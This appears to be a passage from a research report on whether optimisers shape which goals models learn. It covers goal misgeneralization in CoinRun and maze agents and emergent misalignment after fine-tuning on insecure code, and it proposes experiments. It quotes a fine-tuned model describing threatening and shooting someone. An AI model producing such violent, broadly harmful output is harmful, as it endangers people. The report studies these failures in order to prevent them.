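One of Shah and colleagues' examples is simple enough that we can work out what different optimisers would learn. An assistant books flights for Alice, who likes low prices and dislikes stops and night flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, then books the one with the highest score. It has to infer the weights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night.

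The assistant in the paper searches for weights that reproduce these choices. If a programmer instead trained the weights with the logistic loss, with each comparison between the chosen flight and a rejected one as a training example, the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers would determine the ratio between the weights that each method approaches.

| | Price | Each stop | Night flight |
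|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Gradient descent | 3 | −17 | 12 |
| Sign descent | 1 | −4 | 4 |
| Coordinate descent | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All four rows reproduce both of Alice's choices. But if both flights were non-stop, she would take a cheap day flight over an expensive night flight. The assistants trained with gradient descent and sign descent would both book the expensive night flight, while the one trained with coordinate descent would be indifferent. The gradient descent and sign descent assistants can also disagree with each other. Given a choice between a non-stop day flight at a price of 4 and a one-stop night flight at a price of 5, the gradient descent assistant books the day flight and the sign descent assistant books the night flight.

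So geometry can determine which goal a simple system learns. But no method recovered Alice's dislike of night flights, because the data contained no evidence of it. The theorem for linear classifiers also doesn't cover the deep networks that play CoinRun, so we need experiments to find out how much the optimiser matters for them.

### What the experiments varied

Langosco and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO and Adam. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and with RMSProp, and their agents misgeneralised in the same way. RMSProp rescales gradients much as Adam does, so this is weak evidence that the result would hold for an optimiser with a substantially different geometry. Shah and colleagues used Adam for their own grid-world experiments. Neither group trained agents on the same task with two optimisers and compared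 them.

Other factors had large effects. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin. Two parts of a single agent, trained by the same optimiser, could also learn different proxies. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor, which chooses the moves, ran straight through each of the 114 times it got there.

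In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals an agent will learn. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects. An agent trained to find a red cross could learn to prefer either a black cross or a red ring and do equally well in training. Shape tended to matter more than colour. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, however, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both experiments used PPO and convolutional networks, so whether an agent favours shape or colour depends on other details.

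In Brown and Young's model, an agent trained from scratch on a goal with features φ gives another object, with features φ′, the relative value

$$\frac{\varphi'^\top M\varphi}{\varphi^\top M\varphi}$$

where M is a matrix estimated from the agents' choices. A linear model trained on one example with the preconditioner M obeys the same formula. If M counts shape four times as heavily as colour, an agent trained on a red cross values a black cross at 0.8 and a red ring at 0.2. If M counts them equally, both are worth 0.5. A different optimiser might therefore show up as a different M. But all the agents used PPO, with one seed each, and the researchers interpret M as a property of the network's architecture. Their results can't separate out the optimiser's contribution.

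### Changing the objective instead

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reduced goal misgeneralization by changing the training objective. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward in a given maze. If an adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret, it will choose ones where the cheese is elsewhere, because the mouse can lose as much as 1 there.

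They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected reward on any mix of the mazes is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole maze. In the corner experiment, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods produced it with 1%, and some with less. Poor estimates of regret could undo the benefit. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

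A new objective changes which policies count as good. The optimiser's geometry affects which policy training reaches when the objective ranks several as equal or nearly equal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Adam with the same learning rate for every method, so they varied the objective and kept the geometry fixed. They say their theory shows when misgeneralization is possible and does not model inductive bias. Their mazes would still be good for comparing optimisers. When the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in 1,000, an optimiser that learns rare patterns sooner, as Muon does in some of the small-network experiments, might learn the intended goal from fewer corrective examples.

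### Emergent misalignment

A similar problem in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on code with security flaws (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary remarks such as "I am bored".

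In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked two versions of the same model to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the one fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to cause harm. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that models learn the broad rule more easily. The optimiser could strengthen or weaken this implicit bias of training. Fine-tuning may also make a model forget some of its safety training, which would add to the misbehaviour.

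Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, two with 32 billion parameters and the smaller Phi-4, on data such as insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Other language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for harmless or well-aligned answers. In most cases, misalignment rose as training loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. After equal numbers of steps, a model trained with a faster optimiser would therefore look more misaligned than one trained with a slower optimiser, even if the relationship between loss and misalignment were the same for both.

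### Different schedules, similar alignment

The researchers then tried to steer training towards a better-aligned solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, because larger steps partway through training might move the model from one solution to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps per run. Some runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts that raise it again. Others used cyclic schedules, which repeatedly raise and lower it.

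To look for such a solution, they defined the Max Score Difference. Take every pair of runs A and B in which A has the lower training loss, and find

$$\max_{L_A<L_B}\,(s_A-s_B)$$

where L is a run's training loss and s is its alignment score. If A has a loss of 0.9 and a score of 70, and B has a loss of 1.0 and a score of 66, the pair contributes 4. A large value would mean that one run had learned the narrow task better and stayed better aligned, against the usual trend. The table gives the results for harmlessness scores.

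| Number of test questions | General user questions | Harmfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | – |
| 320 | – | 2.1 |

On the largest question sets, no schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at equal or lower loss. The differences look substantial with 24 questions, but the measure is the largest of many noisy differences, so chance inflates it. It shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. Training loss still predicted alignment well, with a correlation of 0.75 between loss and harmlessness on the 320 questions.

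This null result is only indirect evidence about optimisers. The experiment varied how the step size changed over time, not the norm that determines the direction of the steps, and the paper doesn't name the optimiser. In the linear models from earlier sections, changing the step size doesn't change the solution gradient descent reaches, but changing the norm often does. Changing the norm might therefore produce new solutions even though changing the schedule didn't.

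The schedules may also have explored very little. Cyclic runs with the same learning-rate setting had nearly identical loss curves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all misaligned. They tested the schedules on one model and one dataset, using LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change.

### What an adequate test needs

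A direct comparison of optimisers on emergent misalignment appeared in 2026, but this report does not assess it. What any such comparison requires depends largely on how sensitive emergent misalignment is to other choices.

Each optimiser needs its own learning-rate search. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at about 3% of the default learning rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but lost 76.5% of its misalignment. An experimenter who tuned one optimiser well and gave another an unnecessarily high rate could mistake a learning-rate effect of this size for an effect of the optimiser's geometry.

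Comparing one final model per optimiser isn't enough either. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment until later. Researchers should therefore plot misalignment against loss on the narrow task, using many learning rates and complete runs of different lengths, and compare the optimisers along the whole curve, much as the studies of forgetting did.

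Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned every model on secure code and measured misalignment as the difference between the secure and insecure versions. Repeating this control for each optimiser would show whether an optimiser makes models generalise more broadly from bad examples or damages safety training regardless of the data. Researchers should also vary the pretraining optimiser, because fine-tuning an AdamW-pretrained model with Muon tends to increase forgetting.

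Whether a model becomes misaligned can depend heavily on the random seed. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code, two became significantly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. If misalignment appeared in 50% of runs with one optimiser and 20% with another, by a standard calculation it would take nearly 40 seeds per optimiser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Comparing average scores instead of counting misaligned runs could require fewer seeds, but two or three would reveal only very large effects.

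The test also needs models that can become misaligned. When trained on insecure code, only models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned, so a comparison on small models might find no difference between optimisers simply because none of the models misbehaved. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested, but the misalignment appeared early and was hard to separate from learning the task. An experiment should include both kinds of data.

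Behavioural tests should use unfamiliar situations and cover several kinds of misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, violence and the pursuit of power, along with a separate test of truthfulness. Of the 15 cases that got worse on at least one test, only five got worse on both. An optimiser could therefore look safer on one test and more dangerous on another.

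To test whether the optimiser affects goal misgeneralization, researchers could train CoinRun agents with SGD, Adam and Muon on levels where the coin is always at the end, then move the coin and compare agents that had earned the same training reward. Agents that ignore the coin still sometimes touch it by accident, so researchers would also need to measure how often agents hit an invisible coin, as Langosco and colleagues did. Agents also generate their own training data by playing, so optimisers could lead to different goals by changing that data. Training new networks with each optimiser to imitate the same recorded games would show whether a difference remains when the data are identical.
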